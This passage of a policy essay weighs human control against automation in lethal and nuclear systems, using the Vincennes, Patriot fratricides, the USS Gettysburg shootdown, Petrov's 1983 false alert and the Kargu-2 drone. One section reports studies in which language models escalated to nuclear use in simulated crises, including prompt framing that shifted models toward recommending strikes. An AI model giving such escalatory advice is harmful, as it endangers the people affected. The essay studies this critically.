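An unspoken norm is difficult to prove, but the ban campaign provides some evidence for this one. In 2013 even Human Rights Watch was content with lighter rules for defensive systems. What happened after the fratricides is partly evidence against the norm, because the Air Force took away the Patriot batteries' authority to fire and the Army later changed its training. Bode and Watts see such changes as tactical and say that nobody has seriously reconsidered whether to keep adding automation.

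### Better control or prohibition?

Someone could accept nearly all of this and still oppose a ban. They could treat the accidents as an argument for better control, which would mean giving operators more information if they lacked it and training them to question the machine if they trusted it too much.

Scharre favours a version of this reply. He wants machines to do the tasks that need speed and precision while a person stays involved as a moral judge and a safeguard against failure. His model is C-RAM, which the US military designed after the Patriot fratricides to protect bases from rockets and mortar shells. The system automatically marks the airspace around friendly aircraft as a no-fire area. A person then checks that the target is a rocket or mortar shell, and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, before allowing the system to fire.

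He also describes an American air attack in Serbia in 1999. The crew of an F-15E were guiding a missile towards a suspected radar, using a camera in the missile's nose. Twelve seconds before impact the picture cleared and showed what looked like a church steeple. With about three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the missile into an empty field.

That officer had far less time than the soldiers who shot down the Tornado, who had about a minute. But he could see the target, while they had a symbol on a screen and an unanswered IFF challenge. In rules on human control, independent evidence may be as important as extra time.

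Bode and Watts agree that training is necessary but say it is "not a panacea". They see control and prohibition as compatible. For control to be meaningful, they say, operators must understand the system, know the situation and be able to question the machine. They would write these conditions into a treaty as hard limits on development. They think a weapon should be illegal if nobody can operate it in a way that meets them.

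Armed forces can promise better control and then not provide it, which is a good reason to doubt that better control makes law unnecessary. Hawley's complaints about Patriot training after 2003 illustrate the problem. A binding standard would at least give other governments something to hold armed forces to.

The argument is less convincing as an answer to Scharre and Hawley on missile defence. No operator can examine every decision a machine makes when dozens of missiles arrive together, so the standard, applied strictly, might outlaw the modes that would save the most lives in such an attack. A treaty could avoid this by counting earlier decisions as control, such as an officer's choice to switch on automatic mode for ten minutes in airspace closed to friendly aircraft. But Bode and Watts give most weight to control at the moment of use, so this solution is hard to reconcile with their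 approach. A treaty could also exempt defences against missiles and rockets, which Human Rights Watch once treated separately, but the exemption would cover the mode Patriot was probably in when it killed the F-18's pilot.

### Objections that need no accident

Many ban advocates would object to autonomous weapons even if the machines never hit the wrong target. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch said that people should never delegate life-and-death decisions on the battlefield to machines (Human Rights Watch, 2013). Stop Killer Robots campaigns against "digital dehumanisation", its term for how technology can reduce the value placed on human beings.

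If these objections are right, they apply to a perfectly accurate weapon as much as to a faulty one, so neither better sensors nor evidence that machines make fewer mistakes than soldiers would answer them. The accidents cannot strengthen the objections much either. On the Vincennes, people decided to kill, and the result was terrible for reasons unrelated to delegating that decision to a machine.

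The accountability objection is partly moral and partly practical. The essay in Common Dreams points out that a war-crimes prosecutor has to prove both a guilty act and a guilty mind. It argues that if a weapon chose its target in a way its operator could not foresee, war crimes could occur with no one to hold criminally responsible.

The incidents are relevant to the argument about accountability, but they complicate it. People were in charge of the Vincennes and approved the attack on the Tornado, yet nobody was punished for either. Keeping a person in control does not guarantee that anyone will be held accountable for a mistake, but it gives investigators someone whose decisions they can examine. They might not have that with an autonomous weapon.

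## Would more capable autonomy have prevented the deaths?

Some opponents of a ban use the same accidents to argue that letting machines take over more of the decision might reduce mistaken killings, because people under attack misread displays and fit the facts to what they already believe. Their strongest example is the Vincennes, whose Aegis system correctly measured the airliner's climb while the crew reported a descent.

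### Who argues for more autonomy

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), the roboticist Ronald Arkin gave six reasons to expect that robots could one day follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can wait when it is unsure of a target. It could have better sensors than a person, act without fear or anger, and combine more information faster. It could also watch the soldiers beside it and report violations. Finally, robots need not be prone to "scenario fulfilment", the habit of bending new information to fit an existing belief, which Arkin called a factor "believed partly contributing" to the Vincennes shootdown.

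Three years later, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin made the point more strongly, writing that such failings "are believed to have led to" the loss of the airliner. This claim goes beyond the evidence. Navy medical experts proposed scenario fulfilment to explain one petty officer's reports of a descent, and Admiral Crowe doubted that those reports were decisive.

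Arkin is more cautious about armed robots than his critics sometimes suggest. He listed distinguishing combatants from non-combatants among the "daunting problems" still to solve, and his laboratory had tested its prototype only in simulation. In 2013 he supported a moratorium and wanted armed robots introduced gradually, in narrow situations and alongside soldiers. He mentions Patriot as an autonomous weapon already in service, but not as a source of accidents.

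The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a working paper for the CCW's expert group, makes a general case and mentions neither the Vincennes nor Patriot. Many of its examples are about accuracy. In the Vietnam War, American aircraft flew hundreds of sorties against the Thanh Hoa bridge over seven years before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. More accurate missiles would not have saved the airliner or the Tornado, because the missiles hit the aircraft the crews had aimed at.

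The US paper also recommends missiles that find their targets with their own sensors after launch. If Hawley is right about the F-18, a missile of this kind killed the jet's pilot after a false track triggered the launch.

A less prominent argument in the US paper is that troops under attack have little time to take precautions, so robots that keep people further from danger, or automatic defences that stop the first rockets, could give commanders longer to think. This argument fits the Vincennes better, because Captain Rogers had about seven minutes to decide and was fighting gunboats throughout.

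In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), the law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman proposed regulation through codes of conduct that would develop gradually from existing legal and ethical principles. Elsewhere they called a pre-emptive ban "unnecessary and dangerous". They cite Patriot as a defensive weapon already in use. They describe its operators as able to override it, a power the operators also had in 2003.

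In CFR's *Stop the “Stop the Killer Robot” Debate*, Hitoshi Nasu and Christopher Korpela, who teach at the US Military Academy, argue that a weapon's own sensors could make it suspend an attack if they detected civilians or if the information about the target did not match. They do not name any specific accident.

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, sets a stricter condition. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she calls meaningful human control ill-defined and proposes "meaningful human certification" instead. Commanders would first certify that a target is legitimate and state the conditions under which it is. Engineers would then have to prove that the weapon identifies such targets significantly better than people do in similar circumstances. She thinks armed forces would be obliged to use a weapon that passed.

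Cummings builds her argument on two incidents and mentions Patriot only in passing. In 1994, American fighters shot down two friendly helicopters over Iraq. In 1999, a satellite-guided bomb killed three journalists at the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners using faulty maps had chosen the wrong coordinates. She thinks weapons such as the Tomahawk cruise missile already outperform pilots against fixed, well-mapped targets. But in 2019 she judged computer vision based on machine learning far too unreliable for moving targets, which include aircraft approaching a warship or a Patriot battery.

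### What the argument assumes

More autonomy would have prevented a shootdown only if the sensors had captured the right information and a machine acting on it would not have fired. Giving machines this job in general is justified only if the same machine would not cause worse mistakes elsewhere.

The assumption about sensors holds for the Vincennes. Aegis tracked the airliner correctly and recorded no military code from it, so software that relied on the recorded track would have avoided the identification supervisor's mistake.

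The Patriot cases give less support to the idea that more capable autonomy would have prevented the deaths. The Tornado sent no IFF reply, and its path briefly resembled a missile's. A more capable system probably could not have told the two apart until the aircraft changed course. For the F-18, the answer depends on which account is right. If interference produced the track, the radar data were false, and a faster or calmer decision based on them would still have been wrong.

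### An accurate altitude does not identify an airliner

Aegis measured the aircraft's height but did not determine what the aircraft was. Fighters also climb after take-off. Iranian F-14s on patrol flew at about the airliner's speed, used the same airport, and could fly along a civilian air corridor. Military aircraft can also send Mode III codes.

How much the climb should have reassured anyone depends on what they already had reason to expect. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90 per cent of airliners on that route would be climbing steadily at that point, compared with 15 per cent of attacking fighters. If an airliner and a fighter were equally likely beforehand, the climb would raise the chance of an airliner to about 86 per cent. If the gunfight and the intelligence warnings had made a fighter four times as likely as an airliner, the climb would raise it to only 60 per cent. The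 route and the transponder code would push the figure higher, but even a careful analysis by a machine would probably have left the aircraft's identity uncertain.

Someone then has to decide how sure the machine must be before it fires, or before it holds its fire. Arkin argues that a robot can risk waiting because it is expendable. But a machine controlling the Vincennes's missiles would have been defending hundreds of sailors, and their lives would count in the decision even if the machine were expendable.

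His point applies better to the Tornado. The soldiers were some miles from the radar, so the Patriot battery could have waited to see whether the target changed course, at the risk of losing equipment. That risk was serious, because the radar also protected other people from ballistic missiles, but it was probably more acceptable.

### Four changes, three shootdowns

Capability and authority are separate, so the table changes one at a time. More capability means the system classifies better but a crew still decides whether to fire. More authority means the same system could fire without approval.

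| Change | Vincennes | Tornado | F-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More capability | Might have flagged a likely airliner, if the crew noticed and believed it | Probably enough, if a narrower missile profile excluded the aircraft | Helps if the radars misread the aircraft; a false track needs a different fix |
| More authority | Depends on the firing rule | Fires anyway, perhaps sooner | Fires anyway, with no standby to delay it |
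| Both | Probably holds fire, if its rules tolerate doubt | No better than capability alone | No better than capability alone |
| Better warning to the crew | "Radar shows this aircraft climbing" contradicts the report directly | "A friendly aircraft with a dead transponder could look like this" might have won time | "Readying a launcher will fire it" corrects the order, if Hawley is right |

For the Vincennes, two plausible firing rules give opposite results. Aegis itself applied the "assumed enemy" label only to aircraft flying much faster than the airliner. A system that fired only on aircraft Aegis had labelled this way would have ignored the airliner, but it would also have ignored a real F-14 on patrol. A system that fired on any aircraft marked "assumed enemy" within 20 miles, whoever applied the label, would have fired on the airliner at that distance, earlier than Rogers did, because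 an operator had already entered the label under the standing order.

Giving Patriot more authority would not have corrected the mistake, because Patriot's own software made it. Removing the operator's approval would only have removed the chance for the operator to refuse. According to Riggs's sources, officers refused at least twice in the same war, and a system with full authority might have fired both times.

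The best argument for giving a more capable machine the authority to act comes from the Vincennes. The crew did not look at a correct altitude, so they might not have looked at a correct classification either, and a machine that did not need their attention could have avoided the problem. But authority to block a launch would have been enough, and that is much less dangerous than authority to start one. Since a mistaken block would leave the ship unable to defend itself, the crew would still need a way to override it, and a frightened crew might override a correct block.

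Warnings do surprisingly well across the cases in the table. They address the specific mistaken belief in each case and leave the crew able to refuse. But they are also the easiest remedy to think of afterwards. A designer who didn't know which mistake to expect would have had to choose among hundreds of possible alerts, and operators who see too many alerts stop reading them.

### Replaying the data through a modern classifier

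An engineer could feed the recordings from the Vincennes, second by second, into a modern classifier and see when it labelled the aircraft civilian. If it did so with confidence before the seventh minute, that would show that the information was sufficient and that software could use it in time. The engineer could then remove the inputs one by one to see whether the label depended on the climb, the corridor or the transponder code.

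A correct answer on this one flight would prove little about how reliable the classifier was. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, one correct answer is compatible with software that gets such flights wrong up to 95 per cent of the time. The engineer also knows the right answer in advance, and the flight is so famous that it could easily have influenced the design or the training data.

A program that called every aircraft an airliner would pass this test. A fair test would therefore also need recordings of real attacks, including attacks by pilots who imitated airliners because they knew the software would not target them. Few such recordings are likely to exist, so most of the attacks would have to be simulated.

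A replay also cannot show how the crew would have responded to a classifier's answer, because the tapes record what happened after people decided that they were facing an F-14. If the classifier had contradicted them in minute 4, Rogers might have held his fire, asked for another check, or trusted the officers he knew over new software.

The Patriot cases left less data to replay. According to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working when the F-18 was shot down, so there is no recording to run through the classifier. For the Tornado, the useful experiment would be to extend the flight path by a few seconds and see how soon the software changed its classification, which would show how long the Patriot crew needed to wait.

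### Mistakes on other days

An automated system that would not have fired on Iran Air Flight 655 could still shoot down other airliners. Suppose that a classifier correctly identifies 99 per cent of airliners and 99 per cent of attackers, and that a fleet encounters 9,990 airliners and 10 attackers. The classifier will misidentify about 100 airliners as attackers, roughly ten for every real attacker. If it has authority to fire, it will attack those airliners. If it only advises the crew, it will give about 100 false alarms, and crews may learn to ignore it.

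Most airliners are easy to recognise, so a real system might do far better than 99 per cent on ordinary days. But a good average could hide poor performance on the hard cases that matter, such as a late flight leaving a military airport during a battle.

Cummings would address this by requiring proof that the weapon performs well compared with people "in similar circumstances". Her test would have to include friendly aircraft with broken transponders for Patriot, and airliners flying over a gunfight for Aegis. Such a test is difficult because, as she admits, engineers do not know how to predict when machine-learning software will misidentify something. She puts the burden of proof on manufacturers and armed forces, and would end the American policy of indemnifying manufacturers against battlefield accidents.

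The Army sent Patriot to war with a misidentification fault that its own tests had revealed. Her certification proposal would therefore have helped the Tornado's crew only if a certifier could have kept Patriot out of service or restricted its use until the Army fixed the fault.

### The Gettysburg, after 36 years of upgrades

The Navy has kept improving Aegis since 1988, so later incidents offer a rough test of whether better technology ended such errors. Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Both airmen in the first jet ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet. The cruiser tracked a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook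 fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025).

The Gettysburg had a far more advanced Aegis system than the Vincennes and could combine data from many networked sensors, as TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* pointed out. The Gettysburg's crew still mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. Yemen's Houthi forces had fired missiles and drones at the carrier group that night, hours after the group's first strikes on them.

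The Vincennes's consoles gave the right altitude, although a naval analyst told the American Homefront Project (2025) that the Vincennes showed how "what you see on the screen can sometimes be deceptive". That description fits the Gettysburg better, because its systems showed the jets as "unknown" rather than friendly.

Several sources of information had failed together. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser's IFF had broken down repeatedly during the deployment, as had Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions and identities. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar. The sailors on duty did not know that the IFF was not working.

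Part of the IFF problem was in the software. A Navy officer told reporters that the fault affected ships across the fleet, and another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the shootdown. However, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the official summary issued that day, does not mention software and attributes the shootdown to a lack of joint training, backup and cohesion.

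The investigators blamed the captain most heavily. They called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" given everything he could have known, and found that people across the carrier group had enough information and time to prevent the mistake. They also faulted the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and taken no part in planning that day's strikes.

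People outside the ship could not stop it either. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that someone radioed "Stop shooting at us" and that an officer on watch for the carrier group gave no cease-fire order for almost five minutes. The Navy redacted much of the investigation report before publishing it, so outsiders cannot fully check how the investigators weighed the captain's choices against his equipment.

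Aegis already had an automatic safeguard against this kind of mistake, according to Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, he writes that the system sends a coded IFF challenge before any missile launch and will not fire if the aircraft gives a valid reply. He thinks the safeguard failed because IFF messages sometimes got stuck in the ship's software. Another operator had recognised the jet from its radar emissions but reported it by pressing a button, and that message got stuck too. Eyer wrote before the Navy published its investigation and relied on unnamed sources, but the published findings also describe serious faults in the IFF and Link 16.

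If Eyer is right, the Gettysburg case shows a weakness in giving machines only the authority to block a launch. The block depended on a friendly reply getting through, so it failed when the crew needed it most. More authority to fire would not have fixed this, because the software would still have been missing the same messages. A prominent alert that the IFF had failed might have helped more, because the crew would have known to give little weight to the word "unknown".

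The shootdown shows that decades of upgrades had not ended such errors, but the upgrades may still have made them rarer. The Navy had more than 30 surface ships in sustained combat around the Red Sea, and by one count in the investigation the Houthis had tried to attack its forces more than 200 times. The Gettysburg's captain made the decision to fire, so the incident did not test a machine with that authority.

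### The losses of 2026

Newer cases are harder to use. When three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait in 2026, early accounts blamed Kuwaiti ground-based air defences, and then a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026). New Lines Magazine still described a Patriot missile as the more likely cause while the investigation was under way. The remedies for an error by an automated battery and an error by a pilot would be very different, so the case could not support either side until investigators determined which had fired.

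On 4 December 2026 an American aircraft brought down an American F-16 in the Middle East, and the F-16's pilot ejected. Phillips (2026) reports in *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft* that two days later the military attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting" by the other aircraft. That phrase could describe a pilot's mistake, a faulty display or a missile that locked onto the wrong jet.

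## The 1983 false alert and the case for human judgment in nuclear warning

The Soviet false alert of 1983 is the best-known case in which a military computer was wrong and a person refused to believe it. Of the four incidents, it gives the most support to the idea that people should stay in charge, but the account of it also depends most heavily on one man's memory.

### The night at Serpukhov-15

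Serpukhov-15 was a bunker near Moscow that received data from Oko, a system of satellites watching the American missile fields for launches. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, a 44-year-old engineer in the Soviet Air Defence Forces, was on duty there on the night of 26 September. His job was to monitor the system and tell his superiors if it detected an attack. Shortly after midnight the computers reported that one intercontinental missile was on its way from the United States. Later they reported four more.

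The alert came at a dangerous time. On 1 September the Soviet military had shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into its airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. The United States was about to station missiles in West Germany that could reach the western Soviet Union within about ten minutes, and Soviet agents abroad were looking for signs of a surprise attack.

Petrov decided that the alarm was false and waited for other evidence of an attack, but none came. Investigators later found that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had lined up with a satellite's view and resembled missile launches. A computer program should have filtered out such reflections but did not, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. Engineers corrected the fault by checking the satellites' reports against data from another satellite in a different orbit.

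### What rests on Petrov's word

The false alert, its cause and the lack of any Soviet response are well established. Witnesses besides Petrov include General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile-defence units and was the first to hear Petrov's report. Votintsev later made the incident public and confirmed that Petrov had acted correctly.

Most of what is known about what Petrov saw and thought during those minutes comes from interviews he gave in 1998 or later, at least 15 years after the alert. Accounts also disagree about what he did. In the usual version, he told his superiors that the system had raised a false alarm. But according to a press article held by the National Security Archive, a research library in Washington, he decided not to notify them of a report he believed was false. Votintsev's testimony does not settle this, because the report he heard could have come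 after the danger had passed. The disagreement matters because Petrov's superiors could have overruled him only if he called them at once.

Petrov told The Washington Post that he had "a funny feeling in my gut", but he also gave three reasons for his decision. He had learned in training that an American first strike would be massive, because it would be meant to destroy the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate, and five missiles could not do that. The satellite system was new, and he did not fully trust it. Ground radar had not detected any missiles.

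Petrov's best reason for judging the alert false was the small number of missiles. His distrust of the new system was a weaker reason, because it would have applied equally to a true alarm. The lack of radar detections became stronger evidence as time passed. It was weak at first because the radars could not see beyond the horizon and would have shown nothing in the early minutes of a real attack.

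Petrov also said that his superiors praised him, promised him a reward and then reprimanded him over paperwork. He believed that rewarding him would have meant punishing the influential scientists responsible for the system. This explanation is plausible, but it is his interpretation.

### The argument for human judgment

Advocates of human judgment cite this episode because the machine was wrong and a person corrected it using knowledge it lacked. Oko's software could report five launches, but it could not consider why anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles. Advocates argue that because nobody can write down every consideration of this kind in advance, a person should assess every warning, and no machine should be able to launch nuclear weapons by itself.

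Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) support the argument's claim about knowledge in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, where they point out that the rule-based systems used in nuclear operations for decades are often brittle because they can only follow the rules they have.

The conclusion is much less certain than the two facts. Petrov had no power to launch anything, and a war would have required his superiors and the Soviet leadership to believe the warning too. They might have doubted it for the same reasons he did. According to *Stanislav Petrov*, an article reposted on the military website RallyPoint, Russia's mission to the UN stated in 2006 that nuclear retaliation requires confirmation from multiple sources. If the Soviet Union followed that rule in 1983, the radars would have failed to confirm the attack whatever Petrov said. But the Russian government had an interest in making its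 nuclear forces sound safe. Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB general who knew the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov, thought Andropov distrusted the Americans so deeply that a false warning could have led the Soviet Union to strike first. Petrov probably reduced the risk of nuclear war that night, but nobody can say by how much.

Another officer might have passed the alert on. Petrov told the BBC that if he had reported an incoming strike, "nobody would have said a word against it". He was an engineer who had doubts about the system, and an officer with less technical knowledge might have trusted it more. A rule requiring human judgment guarantees that someone will be on duty, but that person may not have Petrov's expertise or doubts.

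Petrov's case can make human judgment look indispensable, but the Korean airliner is an uncomfortable comparison. The military service he belonged to had destroyed it 25 days earlier, and people made that decision too, so the case can make human judgment look lethal.

Petrov's one correct decision is weak evidence of how often officers get such decisions right, just as one correct replay of the Vincennes recordings would be weak evidence of a classifier's reliability. An officer who dismissed every alarm would also have been right that night. The American warning centre NORAD had false alerts in 1979 and 1980 too, but governments keep most records of such incidents secret.

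### Why most alarms are false

A nuclear warning system has the same problem as the hypothetical airliner classifier, because real attacks are so rare that most of its alarms will be false. Suppose, using invented figures, that a real attack comes on one day in a million, and that the system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in a thousand. Over a million days, it would probably detect the one real attack but would also raise about 1,000 false alarms, so each alarm would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real.

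A second sensor helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. Suppose it also detects 99 per cent of real attacks and wrongly confirms only one in a thousand of the first sensor's false alarms. The chance that an alert is real also depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. In a severe crisis, that likelihood might be one in a thousand on any given day.

| Chance that an attack is real | Ordinary times | Severe crisis |
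|---|---|---|
| One sensor reports it | about 0.1% | about 50% |
| Both sensors report it | about 50% | about 99.9% |

Petrov's reasoning about the five missiles fits into the same calculation. Suppose only 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with so few missiles, while half of all false alarms would show so few. A report of five missiles is then 50 times more likely in a false alarm than in a real attack. In the severe crisis, this would reduce the chance that a single-sensor warning is real from about 50 per cent to about 2 per cent.

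These figures are a strong argument against launching on a warning from one sensor. In ordinary times, a machine that did so would start about 1,000 nuclear wars by mistake for every real attack it answered. Requiring two sensors to agree is much safer, but only if they do not share a weakness, such as a faulty computer that processes the data from both.

The figures do not show that a person should make the calculation, because a programmer could have built Petrov's knowledge into Oko by having its computers treat any report of a few missiles as a probable fault. The better argument for keeping a person in his role is that no programmer had thought of this, and the next false alarm may require other knowledge that nobody has thought of either. An enemy who learned of a fixed rule could also exploit it by first launching a few missiles at the leadership and expecting the system to ignore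 them.

### Detection, assessment and launch

In 1983 Oko automated detection, which means noticing the signs of a missile launch. Petrov was responsible for the first assessment, which means judging whether those signs amount to an attack. The decision to launch, which means ordering and carrying out a nuclear strike, belonged to people far above him.

Few people would object to automating detection. Nobody can watch whole missile fields from space by eye, and the fix for the 1983 fault included another automatic check. Horowitz and his co-authors think well-designed automation could reduce accidents and give leaders more time in a crisis.

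Braulio Fausto, a Mexican disarmament diplomat, warned that AI's speed could leave less time for decisions and fewer chances to calm a crisis (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*). He also accepted that AI might identify threats more accurately. Both could happen at once. A warning system that saves five minutes gives a leader five more minutes to think, unless the military plans its response around the faster warning.

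The 1983 case is most relevant to the assessment of warnings, a task in which AI is also likely to become useful. The head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it analyse and interpret large amounts of data. The remark leaves unclear whether AI helps to judge missile warnings. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, quoted it in the association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). He fears that faster systems could weaken human oversight of nuclear plans and decisions.

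An officer who only approves a computer's assessment may be little better able to catch an error than the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. Petrov had reason to doubt the system and some knowledge of his own to weigh against its warning. A more reliable system might leave his successors worse prepared, because automation bias would probably grow as false alarms became rarer. Better software is still worth having, but officers would also need independent evidence and practice with false alarms, which that Patriot crew lacked.

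If a machine had been able to launch nuclear weapons on Oko's alert alone, it would have launched them over a false alarm caused by sunlight.

### The case for automatic retaliation

A serious proposal for automated launch does not have to depend on one satellite system. The main argument for automated launch is that it strengthens deterrence. A nuclear-armed state hopes to prevent an attack by convincing its enemies that it would retaliate. That threat would be less convincing if an enemy could kill the state's leaders and cut their communications before they gave an order. A machine that could retaliate without them would remove this incentive to attack.

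By most published accounts, the Soviet Union built something close to this in the 1980s, a system called Perimeter and often known as Dead Hand. Leaders could switch it on during a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it had lost contact with the high command, it would give a few officers in a protected bunker the authority to launch. Soviet planners reportedly considered and rejected a version without the officers.

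Such a system could even make a false alarm less dangerous. Leaders who fear losing their missiles or their lives have to decide within minutes whether to believe a warning. If they know that retaliation will follow even if they die, they can wait to see whether anything explodes. On this view, Perimeter would have made it easier for Petrov's superiors to do nothing.

Horowitz and his co-authors expect automation to appeal most to states that doubt their weapons would survive a first strike. They suggest that a government afraid of a coup might also automate its nuclear forces, so that only a few trusted people control them. Some states might try to intimidate an opponent by threatening to automate their launch procedures.

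Their main reply is that automation is brittle and that people may defer to it in a crisis instead of using their own judgment. Brittleness is the greater concern for automatic retaliation, since there may be nobody left to exercise judgment. An accidental nuclear explosion during a communications failure could look like a successful attack on the capital. Switching the system on only in a crisis reduces the number of days on which this could happen, but accidents and broken communications are most likely during a crisis.

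Automatic retaliation also removes choices that leaders or their successors might want, for example if they learn that the explosion was an accident or that the other side has offered to stop. The system deters only enemies who know about it and believe it works, so a government has a reason to publicize it while hiding the details outsiders would need to judge its safety.

States have other ways to make retaliation credible. They can put missiles on submarines that are hard to find, protect their communications, and decide in advance who takes command if the leaders die. These measures give people time without giving a machine authority to launch, but a state with a few vulnerable missiles may not be able to afford them. The case for automation is therefore strongest for small nuclear powers and weak for the United States and Russia, which have large submarine forces.

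### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Kimball reported that some advocates want AI to play a different role, advising commanders, up to and including the president, on nuclear choices. Researchers have recently tested how large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, behave when they face such choices in a game.

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises two earlier experiments. In one, five models chose each move in a simulated 14-day crisis from 27 options, ranging from negotiating to starting a conflict. All five were prone to sudden escalation, in some cases to nuclear use, and the researchers found no predictable pattern in when it happened. In the other, models differed widely, with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, escalating far more than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models were most aggressive when they played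 the United States. Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 are now several generations old, so these results are a poor guide to how current models would behave.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested whether the language of a prompt affects a model's choices in a simulated nuclear crisis. Nine models played a fictional country, Alpha, competing with its neighbour Beta for a resource called "oranium". Each side chose a level of pressure from 0 (do nothing) to 10 (nuclear launch), and had to arm its weapons publicly at level 9 before it could launch. The researchers scripted the first nine rounds identically in every language, so that any difference in the tenth would come from the language alone. The paper's full title suggests using Japanese to avoid a recommendation to strike.

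Advice about nuclear war should not depend on the language in which the question is asked, so any such effect is a reason for caution. But the game made launching unusually attractive because only Alpha had nuclear weapons, Beta could not retaliate, and a launch won the game. The researchers also presented the decision as a move in an academic game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. The experiment is better evidence that language can influence a model than that a model would recommend a strike in a real crisis.

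*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tests models on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons as well as escalation. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes sophisticated reasoning by leading models in simulated nuclear crises. A model that reasons well in a simulation could still be unsafe to rely on, because it can reason from a false warning.

Petrov had to decide whether an attack was happening, while the models in the oranium game and the 14-day crisis had to choose a response to events they were told had happened. A closer test would give models and trained officers the same mixture of real and false warnings, with some information missing, and count the attacks each group missed and the false alarms each group treated as real.

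### Promises of human control

On 16 November 2024 the United States and China affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, adopted on 1 December 2025, quotes this statement and urges other governments to make similar ones. It also notes that France and Britain have a policy of keeping human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions".

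The French and British wording covers more than the American and Chinese commitment of 2024. If a president ordered a strike because a computer had mistaken sunlight for missiles, the president would still have made the decision, so the 2024 commitment would not have been broken. Petrov's job was to inform that kind of decision. A government could replace him with software and still keep the 2024 commitment, but this would be hard to reconcile with the French and British policy.

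The resolution goes further than either statement. It calls for human control and oversight of the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications, including any AI within it. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that these systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. However, General Assembly resolutions like this one are not legally binding. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved the text in November 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, and the United States voted against it (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (RSIS, 2026) reported that every nuclear-weapon state opposed the resolution or abstained in the final vote.

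A government can vote against the resolution without supporting automatic launch. The United States had already promised human control over nuclear use, and a government can keep that promise while objecting to UN oversight of its command systems. But outsiders can do little to check such a promise, since they cannot inspect the software or watch the officers who use it.

The same division appeared in December 2026, when the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons held their first review conference. They warned that AI in command and early-warning systems could increase nuclear risks and called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine such states boycotted the meeting, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

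## Kargu-2: what an unconfirmed attack can prove

Of the four incidents, only the one in Libya may have involved the kind of weapon that governments now want to regulate. It also has the least evidence. Investigators of the Vincennes had radar tapes, and the RAF held an inquiry into the loss of the Tornado, but the public case that a Kargu-2 chose its own target rests on a short passage in a UN report.

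The Kargu-2 is a four-rotor drone that one person can carry. It can fly for about half an hour and attacks by diving at a target and exploding. Military writers call it a loitering munition because it can circle over an area before attacking.

### The passage

The UN panel monitored the arms embargo on Libya, and much of its report deals with smuggling by ship and aircraft. *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (Majumdar Roy Choudhury, Aoun and colleagues, 2021) mentions the Kargu-2, a drone made by the Turkish company STM, while explaining how foreign weapons had changed the war. With Turkish help, forces allied to the government in Tripoli had broken out of the city and were driving back troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. Combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating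 troops. The panel added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator, and called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

Because the first sentence uses "or", read strictly it would be true even if the larger combat drones, which people fly remotely, had made every attack. The panel probably meant more, because its next paragraph describes "continual harassment" by combat drones and autonomous weapons together, but that paragraph does not name the Kargu-2.

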